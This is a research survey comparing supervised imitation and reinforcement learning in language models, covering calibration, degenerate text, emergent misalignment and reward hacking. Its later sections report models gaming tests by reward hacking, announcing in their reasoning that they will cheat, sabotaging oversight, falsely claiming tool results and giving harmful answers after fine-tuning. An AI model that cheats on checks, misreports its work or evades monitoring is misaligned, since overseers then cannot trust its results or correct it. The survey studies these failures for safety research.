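A model can score low for reasons that have little to do with breakdown or pursuit of the wrong goal. In the experiments of Hou and colleagues, the model fine-tuned on one Qwen3-14B answer per question scored 1.1% on MMLU-Pro, a test in which most questions have ten options. Random guessing would score about 10%, so the scoring program probably could not read many of the model's answers. The RL model scored 45.7%. This test accounts for 3.7 points of the difference between the two models' averages over the 12 tasks, and it is unclear how much of that reflects a difference in reasoning.

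To find out which part of a training method affects how models fail, researchers could train four agents on one task, using cloning, DAgger, offline RL and online RL. Suppose that the task is to find a particular chair in a building, and that a red lamp stands next to the chair in every training scene. The experts and the rewards would both favour the chair. As in the proposed CoinRun test of a clone against an RL agent, all four would have to be closely matched before anything changes. The researchers would then move the lamp to another room and record:

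- whether the agent stopped at the chair, at the lamp or somewhere else, or never stopped
- how direct its route was, and whether it recovered after they pushed it off course
- whether the same agent went to the same place when they repeated the run
- how much the results varied between agents trained with different random seeds

For language models, the equivalent is to score every answer under both the old rule and the new one, and to count unreadable answers separately. Lin and colleagues came closest to this but did not classify the remaining errors.

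If the cloned agent got lost while the other three found either the chair or the lamp, the common view would be wrong about the cause, because DAgger uses no rewards and offline RL does not interact with the environment. If the two agents that had learned from their own runs stayed competent and the other two got lost, experience of their own mistakes would better explain the difference. Rewards would be responsible for goal misgeneralization only if the RL agents went to the lamp more often than imitators that navigated equally well.

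## Confidence and degenerate text in language models

RL-trained language models, like imitation-trained ones, sometimes produce random text, and in several recent experiments SFT gave better calibrated confidence than RL. These results fit poorly with the common view, which implies that only imitation-trained models fail with garbled text or meaningless confidence. However, many of these experiments test models on the same kinds of question as their training data, so they provide less evidence about failures on unfamiliar inputs.

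### Repetition and nonsense in GPT-2

In 2019, even the best pretrained language models could write text that no person would write. Holtzman, Buys and colleagues (2019), in *The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration*, studied GPT-2, which OpenAI had trained only to predict the next token (a word or word fragment) of web pages. They gave it the openings of pages held back from training and had it continue each for up to 200 tokens. The result depended on the decoding method, which turns the model's probabilities into text:

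- Beam search looks for the most probable continuation. It often repeated itself. In a news story about unicorns, it named the same Mexican university again and again.
- Pure sampling picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities. It often became incoherent. In the same story, the unicorns turned into Bolivian cattle that say "Lunch, marge."

With each repetition of a phrase, GPT-2 gave it a higher probability of appearing again. Holtzman and colleagues attribute the incoherence to tens of thousands of unsuitable tokens whose small probabilities add up. If these tokens have a combined probability of 1% at each step, a 200-token text has an 87% chance of containing at least one. GPT-2 must then continue from text unlike its training data, much as a driving model trained by imitation must continue from the edge of the road after drifting there.

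"The Curious Case of Neural Text Degeneration" proposes nucleus sampling, which keeps only the smallest set of tokens whose probabilities add up to at least p. Suppose p is 0.9, three tokens have probabilities of 0.6, 0.25 and 0.1, and thousands of others share the remaining 0.05. The method keeps the three, rescales their probabilities to 0.63, 0.26 and 0.11, and samples from them. This largely avoided both repetitive and incoherent text without changing the model.

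The same imitation-trained network could therefore produce repetitive, incoherent or fluent text, depending on the decoding method. The prompts resembled its training data, so the experiment did not test unfamiliar inputs.

Nucleus sampling has since become routine. For example, *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) used the official settings for Alibaba's Qwen3-8B, which set p to 0.8 and limit each choice to at most 20 tokens. Fluent text is now normal partly because of better decoding, but also because models have improved greatly and most now go through SFT and RL after pretraining.

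### Measuring calibration

Fluent text can mislead readers if the model's confidence does not match its accuracy. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) distinguishes three signs of confidence: the probabilities of the answer's tokens, the confidence the model states in words, and behaviour such as hedging. A model can be well calibrated by one of these and badly calibrated by another.

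The usual measure is expected calibration error (ECE). Researchers sort N answers into bins by confidence, then average the gap between accuracy and confidence, giving larger bins more weight:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ / N) × |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of answers in bin m. The following example has 100 answers in three bins.

| Answers | Average confidence | Share correct | Gap | Contribution to ECE |
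|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.40 | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.010 |
| 30 | 0.70 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.030 |
| 50 | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.15 | 0.075 |

The ECE is 0.115. The model is slightly underconfident in the first bin and overconfident in the other two.

A model can have a low ECE even if its confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. This model gets 67 of the 100 answers right, so its ECE would be 0 if it gave every answer a confidence of 67%, as a predictor that had reverted to a constant answer might. Researchers therefore also report AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is a perfect ranking.

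ECE can also fall even when the model's confidence is no more realistic. If a model is always almost certain, its ECE is roughly its error rate, so anything that makes it more accurate lowers its ECE.

### SFT and RL on familiar questions

Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, citing OpenAI's technical report on GPT-4, write that pretrained models are reasonably well calibrated on multiple-choice questions and that later training makes them less so. That later training includes both instruction tuning, a form of SFT, and RL from human feedback, so we cannot tell from this comparison which of the two worsens calibration. They also checked newer reports for nine models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, and found no calibration results.

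Xie, Liu and Yao (2026), in *Know When You're Wrong*, compared SFT, RL and direct preference optimization (DPO) by training copies of Qwen3-4B on identical data. DPO teaches a model to favour the better of two given answers. The RL algorithm, GRPO, samples several answers to each question and reinforces those that score above the group's average. The table gives averages over seven tests, including commonsense, maths and trivia questions.

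| Model | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before further training | 78.2% | 0.163 | 0.806 |
| After SFT | 82.0% | 0.034 | 0.879 |
| After RL | 80.6% | 0.135 | 0.809 |
| After DPO | 81.3% | 0.117 | 0.785 |

SFT clearly gave the best calibration, but RL and DPO did not increase calibration error, because the starting model had already gone through RL and was overconfident. Xie and colleagues attribute the small improvements in calibration after RL and DPO to higher accuracy.

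The training data covered all seven tests, so these results are in-distribution. For open-ended questions, the researchers measured confidence by asking the model whether its own answer was correct. The training data included these correctness questions too, so SFT gave the model direct practice in judging its own answers.

Better calibration made the models' confidence more useful for deciding when to look things up. Xie and colleagues let the models look up documents for trivia questions whenever their confidence was below a chosen threshold. Changing the threshold from 0.1 to 0.9 barely changed how often the original model looked something up, because its confidence was usually near 0 or 1. After SFT, a model with a threshold of 0.7 looked up documents for 58% of questions and got 95% of the benefit of looking them up for every question.

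Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on maths problems with GRPO, and its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. They conclude that RL worsened its calibration, because its "positive calibration error" rose from 0.312 to 0.362 across five maths tests. This measure counts only the bins where confidence exceeds accuracy, and would be 0.105 in the three-bin example.

On the same tests, however, ordinary ECE fell from 0.311 to 0.248. At least one of these figures must be wrong, because positive error leaves out part of ordinary ECE and so cannot exceed it. Accuracy rose by 11 percentage points, about as much as confidence. It is safer to conclude that the model was very overconfident both before and after RL.

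RL may also make it harder to tell right answers from wrong ones by the model's confidence. Wang, Lou and colleagues (*Calibration-Aware Policy Optimization for Reasoning LLMs*, 2026) compared the confidence of right and wrong answers to the same maths question. As GRPO made a model more accurate, the chance that the right answer had the higher confidence steadily fell. They explain that GRPO does not use confidence when it assigns credit, and tends to make the model more confident in right and wrong answers alike. Xie and colleagues found almost no change in AUROC after RL, but they compared answers across different questions.

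### Why maximum likelihood favours calibration

SFT minimizes the penalty −ln p, a method statisticians call maximum likelihood. Suppose a model cannot tell the questions in some group apart, and the correct answer is "yes" for 70% of them. As with the dog, cat and bird photographs, the average penalty is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies, so the model minimizes it by giving "yes" a probability of 70%.

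Now suppose that RL gives 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model answers "yes" with probability q. Its average reward is

0.7q + 0.3(1 − q) = 0.3 + 0.4q

The expected reward is highest at q = 1, where the model always answers "yes" and gets 0.70, compared with 0.58 at q = 0.7. A model that reaches this optimum is certain every time but right only 70% of the time, so its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.3. The reward depends only on the answer, so a wrong answer receives the same reward whether the model was certain or nearly undecided.

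The argument for SFT assumes that new questions resemble the training data, so it gives no guarantee under distribution shift. Image classifiers trained with the same penalty can be confidently wrong on unfamiliar images. Ma and colleagues argue that RL has a particular problem under distribution shift because a model's probabilities change gradually as its input changes. Near-certainty on a training question should therefore carry over to similar questions, even if they have different correct answers.

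### Calibration on unfamiliar questions

Yaldiz, Spiliopoulou and colleagues (2026), in *Balancing Classification and Calibration Performance in Decision-Making LLMs*, tested SFT and GRPO under a mild shift. They fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on either 500 commonsense questions or 500 prompts to classify as safe or unsafe. They then tested each model on the same data set and on a different one for the same task. The figures below are their ECE results, averaged over the three models. The last column shows a version of RL they designed to improve calibration.

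| Test | Before fine-tuning | SFT | RL | Modified RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense, familiar data set | 0.23 | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.13 |
| Commonsense, unfamiliar data set | 0.12 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.03 |
| Safety, familiar data set | 0.19 | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.08 |
| Safety, unfamiliar data set | 0.19 | 0.09 | 0.15 | 0.10 |

SFT had a lower calibration error than standard RL for every model on every data set. The unfamiliar commonsense questions were easier than the familiar ones (the largest RL model got 94% right, compared with 84%), so the commonsense results do not show that distribution shift improves calibration. On the safety task, the shift raised calibration error by similar amounts after SFT and RL.

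The comparison is seriously confounded because the SFT models answered immediately while the RL models reasoned first. Yaldiz and colleagues define confidence as the probability of the final answer token, and a model's reasoning has usually settled the answer before it reaches that token. To show this, they replaced a model's reasoning with reasoning from a different question that had led to another answer. In 92% to 100% of cases, the model switched to the answer implied by the new reasoning and was still almost certain.

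This kind of confidence measures how clearly the reasoning points to an answer, not how likely the answer is to be right. Part of SFT's advantage may therefore come from leaving out the reasoning. Before Yaldiz and colleagues trained the models, at least 94% of the models' sampled answers already had a confidence above 0.99, which left RL with almost no cautious answers to reinforce.

In *Calibration Collapse Under Sycophancy Fine-Tuning*, Sahoo (2026) measured confidence without any reasoning and found little difference between SFT and RL. Sahoo trained one copy of Qwen3-8B with SFT on trivia questions and another with RL that rewarded agreeing with wrong answers and sounding certain. On multiple-choice exam questions, which neither copy had trained on, ECE was 0.097 before training, 0.099 after SFT and 0.103 after RL, differences that could easily be due to chance. Both kinds of training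 were brief, so this is weak evidence that RL is harmless, but it shows that SFT does not always improve calibration on a different kind of question.

### Remedies and how well they transfer

Modified rewards can make RL-trained models less overconfident. Yaldiz and colleagues added an SFT-style penalty on the final answer token to RL. The penalty pushes the model towards certainty when its answer is right and towards equal probabilities for all the options when its answer is wrong. Accuracy stayed close to that of standard RL, and calibration error fell on both familiar and unfamiliar data sets.

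Other methods have the model state its confidence as a number. In one of them, RLCR, the model gives a confidence c with its answer and earns

z − (c − z)²

where z is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. A wrong answer loses 0.81 if the model states a confidence of 0.9, but only 0.09 if it states 0.3. On average, the model loses least when c equals its actual chance of being right.

Combining accuracy and calibration in one reward can reduce accuracy. Ma and colleagues proved, under certain assumptions, that when a model is overconfident, the changes that would most improve its accuracy conflict with those that would improve its calibration. Their method, DCPO, therefore rewards the answer and the stated confidence separately. On maths tests, a model trained with DCPO had an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.128, compared with 0.372 for the stated confidence of a model trained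 with standard GRPO. The two models were about equally accurate.

Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, identified another obstacle. RL can reinforce only the confidence levels that a model tries, and the three models they examined stated a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers. Their solution, CalibSFT, teaches the model to use the whole range before RL begins. It works as follows:

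1. Have the model answer each training question 50 times, and calculate the share of correct answers.
2. Give each answer a target confidence halfway between that share and its own result (1 if right, 0 if wrong).
3. Select equal numbers of answers for each target level.
4. Train the model to state the target confidence for every answer, but to imitate the reasoning only when the answer is right.

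If 60% of the model's answers to a question are right, the target is 0.8 for right answers and 0.3 for wrong ones. The average target is then 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.6, which equals the model's accuracy.

They trained Qwen3-8B on maths and tested it on eight sets of maths problems and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension. The shift from maths to these other questions is larger than the one Yaldiz and colleagues tested.

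| Training | ECE on maths (familiar) | ECE on other questions (unfamiliar) |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.34 | 0.47 |
| RL for correctness alone | 0.32 | 0.52 |
| CalibSFT alone | 0.14 | 0.25 |
| RLCR | 0.14 | 0.31 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 0.09 | 0.18 |
| DCPO | 0.12 | 0.32 |
| CalibSFT, then DCPO | 0.10 | 0.17 |

RL that rewarded only correctness slightly improved calibration on maths but worsened it on other questions. Accuracy on those other questions also fell, from 45.4% to 43.9%.

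Every remedy in the table reduced error on unfamiliar questions, but error always stayed higher there than on maths. Shift is only part of the reason, because the unfamiliar questions were also harder for the model and its error on them was already higher before training. Supervised training with CalibSFT alone made the model's confidence on these questions more realistic on average but worse at separating right answers from wrong ones, with AUROC falling from 0.66 to 0.61. Adding RLCR raised AUROC to 0.71, and this combination of imitation and RL gave the best results.

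### Random text in RL-trained models

RL can also make a model's reasoning partly illegible. *ZAYA1-8B Technical Report* (Washbourne, Iyer and colleagues, 2026) describes short bursts of seemingly random tokens in the chains of thought, or written reasoning, of a model from the company Zyphra. The tokens were unrelated to the text before them, and the model's reasoning mostly continued as if they weren't there.

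The bursts were a problem because RL could reinforce them. The reward depends on the whole answer's outcome, so when an answer is right, training tends to make all of its tokens more likely, including random ones that contributed nothing. The researchers looked for rare tokens that the model had given a probability below about 1 in 1.9 million. They found this test useful for monitoring but too unreliable for deciding which text to exclude from training.

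When a model writes a few random tokens and still reaches the right answer, its text is less legible but the model is still competent. In more serious cases, the rest of the text also degenerates. *LongCat-Next* (2026) reports that a single token could trigger such a collapse during RL. The trigger was a token that received very different probabilities from two programs running the same model, one to generate text and the other to calculate training updates. The first might give the token a probability above 0.4 while the second gave it only 0.01. For most other tokens in the same text, the two probabilities differed by only about 0.001. The text after such a token became unreliable, the model's choices became much more random, and its reward eventually fell.

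*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that the training and inference programs can produce different results from identical weights because they round numbers differently and add them in different orders. The problem is worse in mixture-of-experts models, which send each token through only a few of their many subnetworks, because a tiny numerical difference can change which subnetworks a token passes through. As a result, supposedly on-policy data comes from a slightly different policy than the one being trained.

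These RL-trained models did produce degenerate text, but they did so during training, on prompts their developers had chosen. The examples therefore show a technical weakness of RL rather than a typical response to unfamiliar inputs. LongCat-Next's developers dealt with the collapses by excluding from further training any text in which the two programs disagreed too strongly.

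## Language models that misbehave on unrelated prompts after fine-tuning

Fine-tuning a language model on a narrow kind of bad example can make it give fluent, harmful answers to unrelated questions. This is called emergent misalignment, and it doesn't fit well with the common view that imitation-trained models break down outside their training distribution while RL-trained models competently pursue the wrong goal. Imitation readily produces it in models that still write well and answer exam questions. RL can produce it too, but in one RL-only experiment, two models learned to cheat on coding tasks and showed almost no other harmful behaviour.

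### Insecure code and unrelated questions

Betley, Tan and colleagues discovered the effect in 2025. They used SFT to train OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for help with Python code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw. The user had not asked for the flaw, and the answer did not mention it. The model then misbehaved in conversations that had nothing to do with code. *Conditional misalignment* (Dubiński, Betley and colleagues, 2026) lists praise for Nazis, lies about facts and dangerous medical advice among the results.

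The usual test consists of eight open-ended questions, such as how to make a quick buck or what the model would ask for if it had one wish. A second language model scores each answer from 0 to 100 for coherence and for alignment, meaning how harmless and well-intentioned the answer is. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (Tagade, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard rule that an answer counts as misaligned if it scores below 30 for alignment and above 50 for coherence.

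In *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment*, Costa and Vicente (2026) repeated the experiment on four models. They also trained a copy of each on secure code as a control. The table gives average alignment scores on the eight questions.

| Model | Before fine-tuning | After secure code | After insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 93.3 | 93.6 | 41.9 |
| GPT-4o | 93.2 | 95.7 | 67.7 |
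| Qwen3 | 93.1 | 82.1 | 61.0 |
| Qwen3.5 | 88.8 | 83.5 | 53.5 |

An average score can hide how much the answers vary. A model that scored 95 on 70% of its answers and 5 on the rest would average 68, about the same as GPT-4o after fine-tuning on insecure code.

None of the four models had a detectable drop in accuracy on a sample of MMLU exam questions, and every answer was a valid letter. SFT had therefore changed how the models behaved far from their training data without making them break down.

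Betley and colleagues also fine-tuned models on a version of the data in which the user asks for insecure code for a legitimate purpose, such as teaching a class. The answers contained the same flaws, but the models did not become broadly misaligned. This suggests that the apparent intention behind the code contributes more to broad misalignment than the code does.

Dubiński and colleagues later found, however, that GPT-4.1 gave misaligned answers 7.1% of the time when the test questions were worded like the classroom requests. They also fine-tuned models on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. When the mixture was 90% insecure code, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time on the standard questions, but 25.0% of the time when the prompt asked for the answer as a piece of Python text. For GPT-4.1, the figures were at most 2.1% and 43.3%. A model can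 therefore pass the standard test and still misbehave when a prompt resembles its training data.

In *Examining the Impact of Data and Training Methods on Emergent and Subliminal Misalignment* (Askin, Ustaomeroglu and colleagues, 2026), misalignment usually spread most strongly to prompts with the same task as the fine-tuning data, and a change of topic made less difference. The study combined three topics (medicine, finance and sport) with four tasks (advice, tutoring, critique and summarizing), fine-tuned a model on harmful answers for one combination at a time, and tested it on all twelve. Some prompts also leave more room for harm than others. A question about a risky investment allows a plausible but harmful answer, whereas a summary of a maths passage is hard to make harmful without making it nonsense.

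### How the filter hides breakdowns

The coherence rule sensibly excludes garbled answers, which can look malicious by accident. But because it excludes them, the headline rate cannot measure how often a model breaks down.

Suppose a fine-tuned model gives 100 answers, of which 20 are incoherent, 16 are coherent and harmful, and 64 are harmless. If researchers exclude the incoherent answers, as Dubiński and colleagues do, the misalignment rate is 16 out of 80, or 20%. If they count all the answers, as Askin and colleagues do, it is 16%. A model with no incoherent answers could produce either figure, so published rates of emergent misalignment do not show whether incoherent answers or coherent, harmful ones are more common. Emergent misalignment does refute the claim that imitation-trained models always fail by breaking down.

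### The same effect after RL

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI tested both training methods in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025). For SFT, they trained GPT-4o on insecure code or on bad advice in eight subjects, including health, law and car maintenance. For RL, they used a grading model to reward the reasoning model o3-mini for insecure code or for inaccurate advice in those three subjects. The researchers then tested the models on 44 prompts and counted an answer as misaligned only if it showed malicious intent or promoted illegal or unethical acts.

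Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and RL both produced broad misalignment, while training on correct answers did not. The RL result is more surprising because the reward is a single number that measures only how well the model's own answer met the grader's criteria. An SFT example contains a whole bad answer, which might carry traces of a malicious author. Wang and colleagues infer that broad misalignment is easy to specify, perhaps because the model already represents it internally.

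The researchers screened out breakdowns in two ways. If an answer was off-topic, garbled, absurd or a refusal, they sampled another. They also limited how long the RL models trained, because longer training on bad answers made the models more misaligned but also more incoherent. They reported the last saved version in which fewer than 5% of answers were off-topic or garbled, and fewer than 15% were incoherent when refusals and absurd answers also counted. They reason that no developer would use a model that gave mostly incoherent answers. Their results show that RL can produce coherent misbehaviour, but not whether further training would have ended in breakdown. One o3-mini model, rewarded for bad health advice, collapsed during training and never became misaligned.

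The experiment used different models for SFT and RL, so it is not a matched comparison. It does suggest that the starting model affects the outcome of RL more than that of SFT. Wang and colleagues repeated both kinds of training on models without safety training. These models became much more misaligned than the ordinary ones after RL, but differed little from them after SFT.

### Persona features

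To find out what had changed inside GPT-4o, Wang and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder. This is a second network that breaks a model's internal activity down into many "features", only a few of which are active at once. Their method worked as follows:

1. Train the autoencoder on GPT-4o's activity as it reads ordinary text, which gave 2.1 million features.
2. Compare each feature's average activity on the test prompts before and after fine-tuning, and keep 1,000 features based on how much their activity rose.
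3. Strengthen each of these features in the original model to see whether it causes misalignment, and weaken it in the misaligned models to see whether it suppresses misalignment.
4. Read the texts that activate the most influential features.

Ten features remained. The most influential one was strongest on quotations from morally questionable characters, so the researchers called it the "toxic persona" feature. Several others were strongest on sarcasm or satire. Strengthening the toxic persona feature made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. The researchers again kept incoherent answers to 10% or less, so these tests also favoured coherent misbehaviour.

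One explanation is that a language model learns from its pretraining text to imitate many kinds of characters. Fine-tuning on bad answers then makes the model more likely to imitate the characters who would give them, and those characters behave badly in other ways too.

Some invented numbers show how this could work. Suppose a model initially acts as a helpful character 99% of the time and a malicious one 1% of the time. The helpful character would slip a flaw into a user's code once in 1,000 requests, and the malicious one half the time. By Bayes' rule, a single insecure answer raises the probability of the malicious character to

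(0.01 × 0.5) / (0.01 × 0.5 + 0.99 × 0.001) ≈ 83%

If the user asks for the flaw to teach a class, both characters would probably write it, so the answer is almost no evidence of which one wrote it. This matches what Betley and colleagues found with classroom requests. Fine-tuning favours whatever makes the training answers more probable, though it does not literally apply Bayes' rule.

Two other observations support the explanation. In their written reasoning, some RL-trained models described themselves as playing a "bad boy" or another persona unlike ChatGPT. The misalignment was also easy to reverse. After 35 training steps of four secure-code examples each, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers only 0.1% of the time. Training on correct health advice worked almost as well. A model that had lost its original character would probably not have recovered it so quickly.

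### Whether the misbehaviour is consistent

A coherent answer does not show that a model has a goal, or even a stable character. In *Characterizing the Consistency of the Emergent Misalignment Persona*, Weckauff, Zhang and Andriushchenko (2026) fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model on six kinds of bad data. They measured how often it gave harmful answers and then asked it to describe itself.

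Models trained on bad medical advice, risky financial advice or extreme sports advice gave harmful answers. When asked whether a description of an aligned or a misaligned AI system fitted them better, they chose the misaligned one in 96% to 100% of trials. Weckauff and colleagues call these "coherent-persona" models. Models trained on insecure code, security advice or legal advice also gave harmful answers but chose the aligned description every time, and the researchers call them "inverted-persona" models.

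A second test showed the same division. Each question paired one of the model's own answers with an alternative, and the model chose the one it was more likely to have written. The model trained on financial advice chose its own very harmful answers 99% of the time. The model trained on insecure code chose its own very harmful answers only 14% of the time, but chose its harmless ones 97% of the time.

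A model with an inverted persona behaves harmfully but calls itself aligned. This could mean that its harmful behaviour and its self-description are independent of each other. A preliminary analysis of the models' internal activity supports this, because the patterns associated with each were almost unrelated. But a model concealing a harmful aim would also call itself aligned, and these tests cannot rule that out.

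The model trained on insecure code also did not reliably give a harmful answer when asked the same question again. When asked each question ten times, it gave at least one harmful answer to 65% of the questions. A model with an independent 10% chance of answering harmfully each time would give about the same result (1 − 0.9¹⁰ ≈ 65%).

Costa and Vicente measured repeatability more directly. They had models play 100 characters and answer 30 questions about morality on a scale from 0 to 5, ten times each. After fine-tuning on insecure code, 73% of GPT-4o's answers were 0 or 5, up from 19% before. Its answers also varied more when the same character answered the same question again. The highest and lowest of the ten answers differed by at least 4 points for 109 of the 3,000 character-question pairs, compared with 2 after fine-tuning on secure code and none before fine-tuning.

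Much of the instability came from fine-tuning itself. Across the four models, a measure of repeatability fell by an average of 75% after fine-tuning on insecure code and 60% after secure code. Answers that varied usually moved by one point after secure code, but often by two or more after insecure code. Costa and Vicente interpret this as damage to the model's ability to play distinct characters, in addition to any shift towards a malicious one.

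Tagade and colleagues reach a similar conclusion from a simpler test. They asked fine-tuned models "Who are you?" 100 times. Most of the emergently misaligned models named their true developer less reliably and gave many different answers. The researchers think this shows the models losing their normal character more than adopting a new one. But a model could be confused about its name and still have consistent aims, so the test is only indirect evidence about whether these models have a goal.

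On the evidence so far, this misbehaviour is not a capability failure, because the models still produce legible text and keep their knowledge. But their harmful behaviour varies between runs and does not always agree with how they describe themselves, so it is weaker evidence of a goal than the behaviour of an agent that repeatedly runs past a coin to the end of a level.

### On-policy data and legible answers

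Imitation-trained models become less coherent in some of these experiments, and the source of the example answers seems to matter. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o on several sets of human-written answers and code. After only 5 to 10 training steps, some of the models gave answers that were both incoherent and misaligned. This happened with good examples as well as bad ones, and the toxic persona feature was not very active. With the usual limits on incoherence, less than 1% of answers were misaligned.

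These models are closer to the breakdown that the common view predicts. For example, a model trained on ordinary, harmless Python functions gave incoherent answers 8% of the time and apparently misaligned ones 2% of the time. Models were less incoherent when trained on examples that GPT-4o had first rewritten with minimal changes. Many of the changes were hard to notice, so the incoherence probably arose because people write differently from the model, not because anything was wrong with what they wrote.

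An experiment with Llama-3.2-1B, a small Meta model, compared fine-tuning on 6,000 answers from stronger models with fine-tuning on the model's own answers to the same prompts. Training on the stronger models' answers made it clearly less coherent, and it sometimes restarted an answer partway through. Training on its own answers made it more coherent and slightly better aligned. When the two sets of answers were mixed, coherence rose roughly linearly with the share of the model's own answers and passed its original level when that share reached about half. Longer training might change these results, since a small model could eventually learn more from better answers than from its own.

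A model can become misaligned even when it is trained on its own answers (on-policy data). Askin and colleagues trained a student model on its own answers to harmless prompts, with a misaligned teacher scoring each word. The student became about as misaligned as one that learned from the teacher's full word probabilities on the teacher's answers. It became more misaligned than a student trained on the teacher's answers with supervised fine-tuning (SFT).

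Dubiński and colleagues found that training a model on its own wrong answers, rather than another model's, partly reduced misalignment. They trained GPT-4.1 to give wrong answers to trivia questions, using a prompt that asked for them. When the same prompt preceded the standard test questions, the model gave misaligned answers 11.6% of the time if it had trained on its own wrong answers and 21.6% if it had trained on another model's. The reduction was also large for DeepSeek-V3.1 but not for Qwen3-32B.

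RL normally uses on-policy data, so an RL-trained model may write more legibly than an SFT model for reasons unrelated to rewards. An SFT model trained on its own selected answers would be a fairer comparison.

### Reward hacking and inconsistent misalignment

In the RL experiments at OpenAI, the grader directly rewarded bad answers. A more realistic worry is reward hacking, in which a model earns reward in a way its designers did not intend. In coding tasks, this usually means getting the automatic checks to accept a program that does not solve the problem.

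MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2025 that a model that learned reward hacking in the company's own training tasks became broadly misaligned, for example by cooperating with malicious users and sabotaging work. Outsiders could not repeat the experiment exactly because the model and tasks were private. Golechha, Black and Bloom at the UK AI Security Institute reproduced part of it with open models in *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (2026).

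The researchers told the models about the available hacks in one of two ways. In the "prompt" runs, the instructions described the hacks but asked the model not to use them. In the "document" runs, they first fine-tuned the model on about 70,000 invented articles and papers describing the hacks. RL then rewarded programs that passed the checks.

The table shows some of the most misaligned prompt runs and all the document runs that learned to hack. The colleague test describes a situation in which the model could gain power at a company by framing a human colleague.

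| Model and method | Open-ended questions | Colleague test | Average of six tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 7B, prompt | 2.1% | 18% | 4.0% |
| GPT-OSS-20b, prompt | 1.3% | 4% | 4.1% |
| Olmo 32B, prompt | 1.2% | 27% | 6.4% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 1 | 2.5% | 65% | 12.8% |
| Olmo 7B, documents, run 2 | 3.5% | 39% | 10.0% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 1 | 2.1% | 25% | 6.3% |
| Olmo 32B, documents, run 2 | 2.7% | 15% | 5.7% |

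The models learned to hack in most runs, but misalignment varied widely. A single test often accounted for most of the average misalignment score. In the first document run of Olmo 7B, the colleague test contributed 10.8 of the 12.8 percentage points (65/6). GPT-OSS-120b, the largest model, showed little increase in misalignment in the prompt runs. When the researchers accidentally combined prompts with documents, the model became less misaligned than before.

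Some of the misalignment also came from imitation. Training on the documents significantly raised the average misalignment score of Olmo 32B and GPT-OSS-120b before any RL. A control version of Olmo 7B that could not hack during RL also became slightly more misaligned, which makes the increase in the hacking version harder to interpret.

Golechha and colleagues had to correct the tests because the original scoring sometimes counted gibberish, confusion or a misread question as misaligned. Without this correction, a capability failure could have looked like pursuit of a harmful goal.

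### Reward hacking without broad misalignment

In July 2026, another group published an experiment that used RL without first teaching the models about hacks. They trained Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 and OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120b on varied coding tasks whose checks had weaknesses. Both models discovered hacks for themselves. GPT-OSS-120b often wrote in its reasoning that it was going to cheat.

The cheating spread to new tasks, including some that differed considerably from those in training, but both models cheated most on coding tasks and on tasks where it was obvious how to earn a high score. On less familiar tasks, they often stopped after trying their first idea, even when a little exploration would have revealed an easy way to score higher.

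The models' other behavior barely changed. On the six misalignment tests of MacDiarmid and colleagues, both models scored close to zero before and after training, except on a test of whether a model would disrupt its own monitoring, which Kimi K2.5 sometimes failed even before RL. The researchers also tried to provoke broader misalignment by telling a model during training that cheating was a sign of a dangerous AI system. Its reward fell briefly, then recovered as it went back to cheating, but it did not start to misbehave in other ways.

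SFT did make both models emergently misaligned when the researchers repeated Betley and colleagues' experiment. On unrelated prompts, the SFT versions gave harmful answers and the RL versions mostly behaved normally, contrary to the common view that SFT models would break down there and RL models would pursue a wrong goal. On tasks like those in training, the RL versions competently pursued something the designers of such tasks would not want. This differs from the goal misgeneralization seen in games, where the reward was correct, because here the reward had favoured cheating. The models also lacked the persistence expected of an agent with a general goal of earning reward.

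An important weakness of this comparison is that the content of the training differed as well as the method. The SFT models learned to write insecure code, while the RL models learned to cheat on tests. Wang and colleagues taught reward hacking both ways. They trained GPT-4o by SFT on 6,000 examples of cheating and studied a version of o3-mini that had learned to cheat through RL. Both scored 0% on the main test of misalignment, although both became more willing to sabotage oversight and to claim results from tools they could not use. However, Taylor and colleagues found in 2025 that SFT on simple examples of cheating made some models broadly misaligned, so the content cannot be the whole explanation.

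### Possible explanations

The group that trained Kimi K2.5 and GPT-OSS-120b considered several reasons why their models stayed mostly well behaved.

One possible explanation is that these models resist emergent misalignment. The SFT result makes general resistance unlikely, though a model could still become misaligned through SFT but not through RL.

Another possible explanation is the variety of hacks. Earlier experiments often had one to three tricks that worked every time. A model that repeats one trick might come to act as "a cheater", while a model that needs many may learn them as separate techniques. The researchers proposed this explanation after seeing the results, and they doubt that their tasks were more varied than Anthropic's.

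Nearly all the tasks involved software, but the models cheated more on some tasks outside coding too, so their misbehavior may not be limited to software. Betley and colleagues also found that models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful answers in ordinary conversation.

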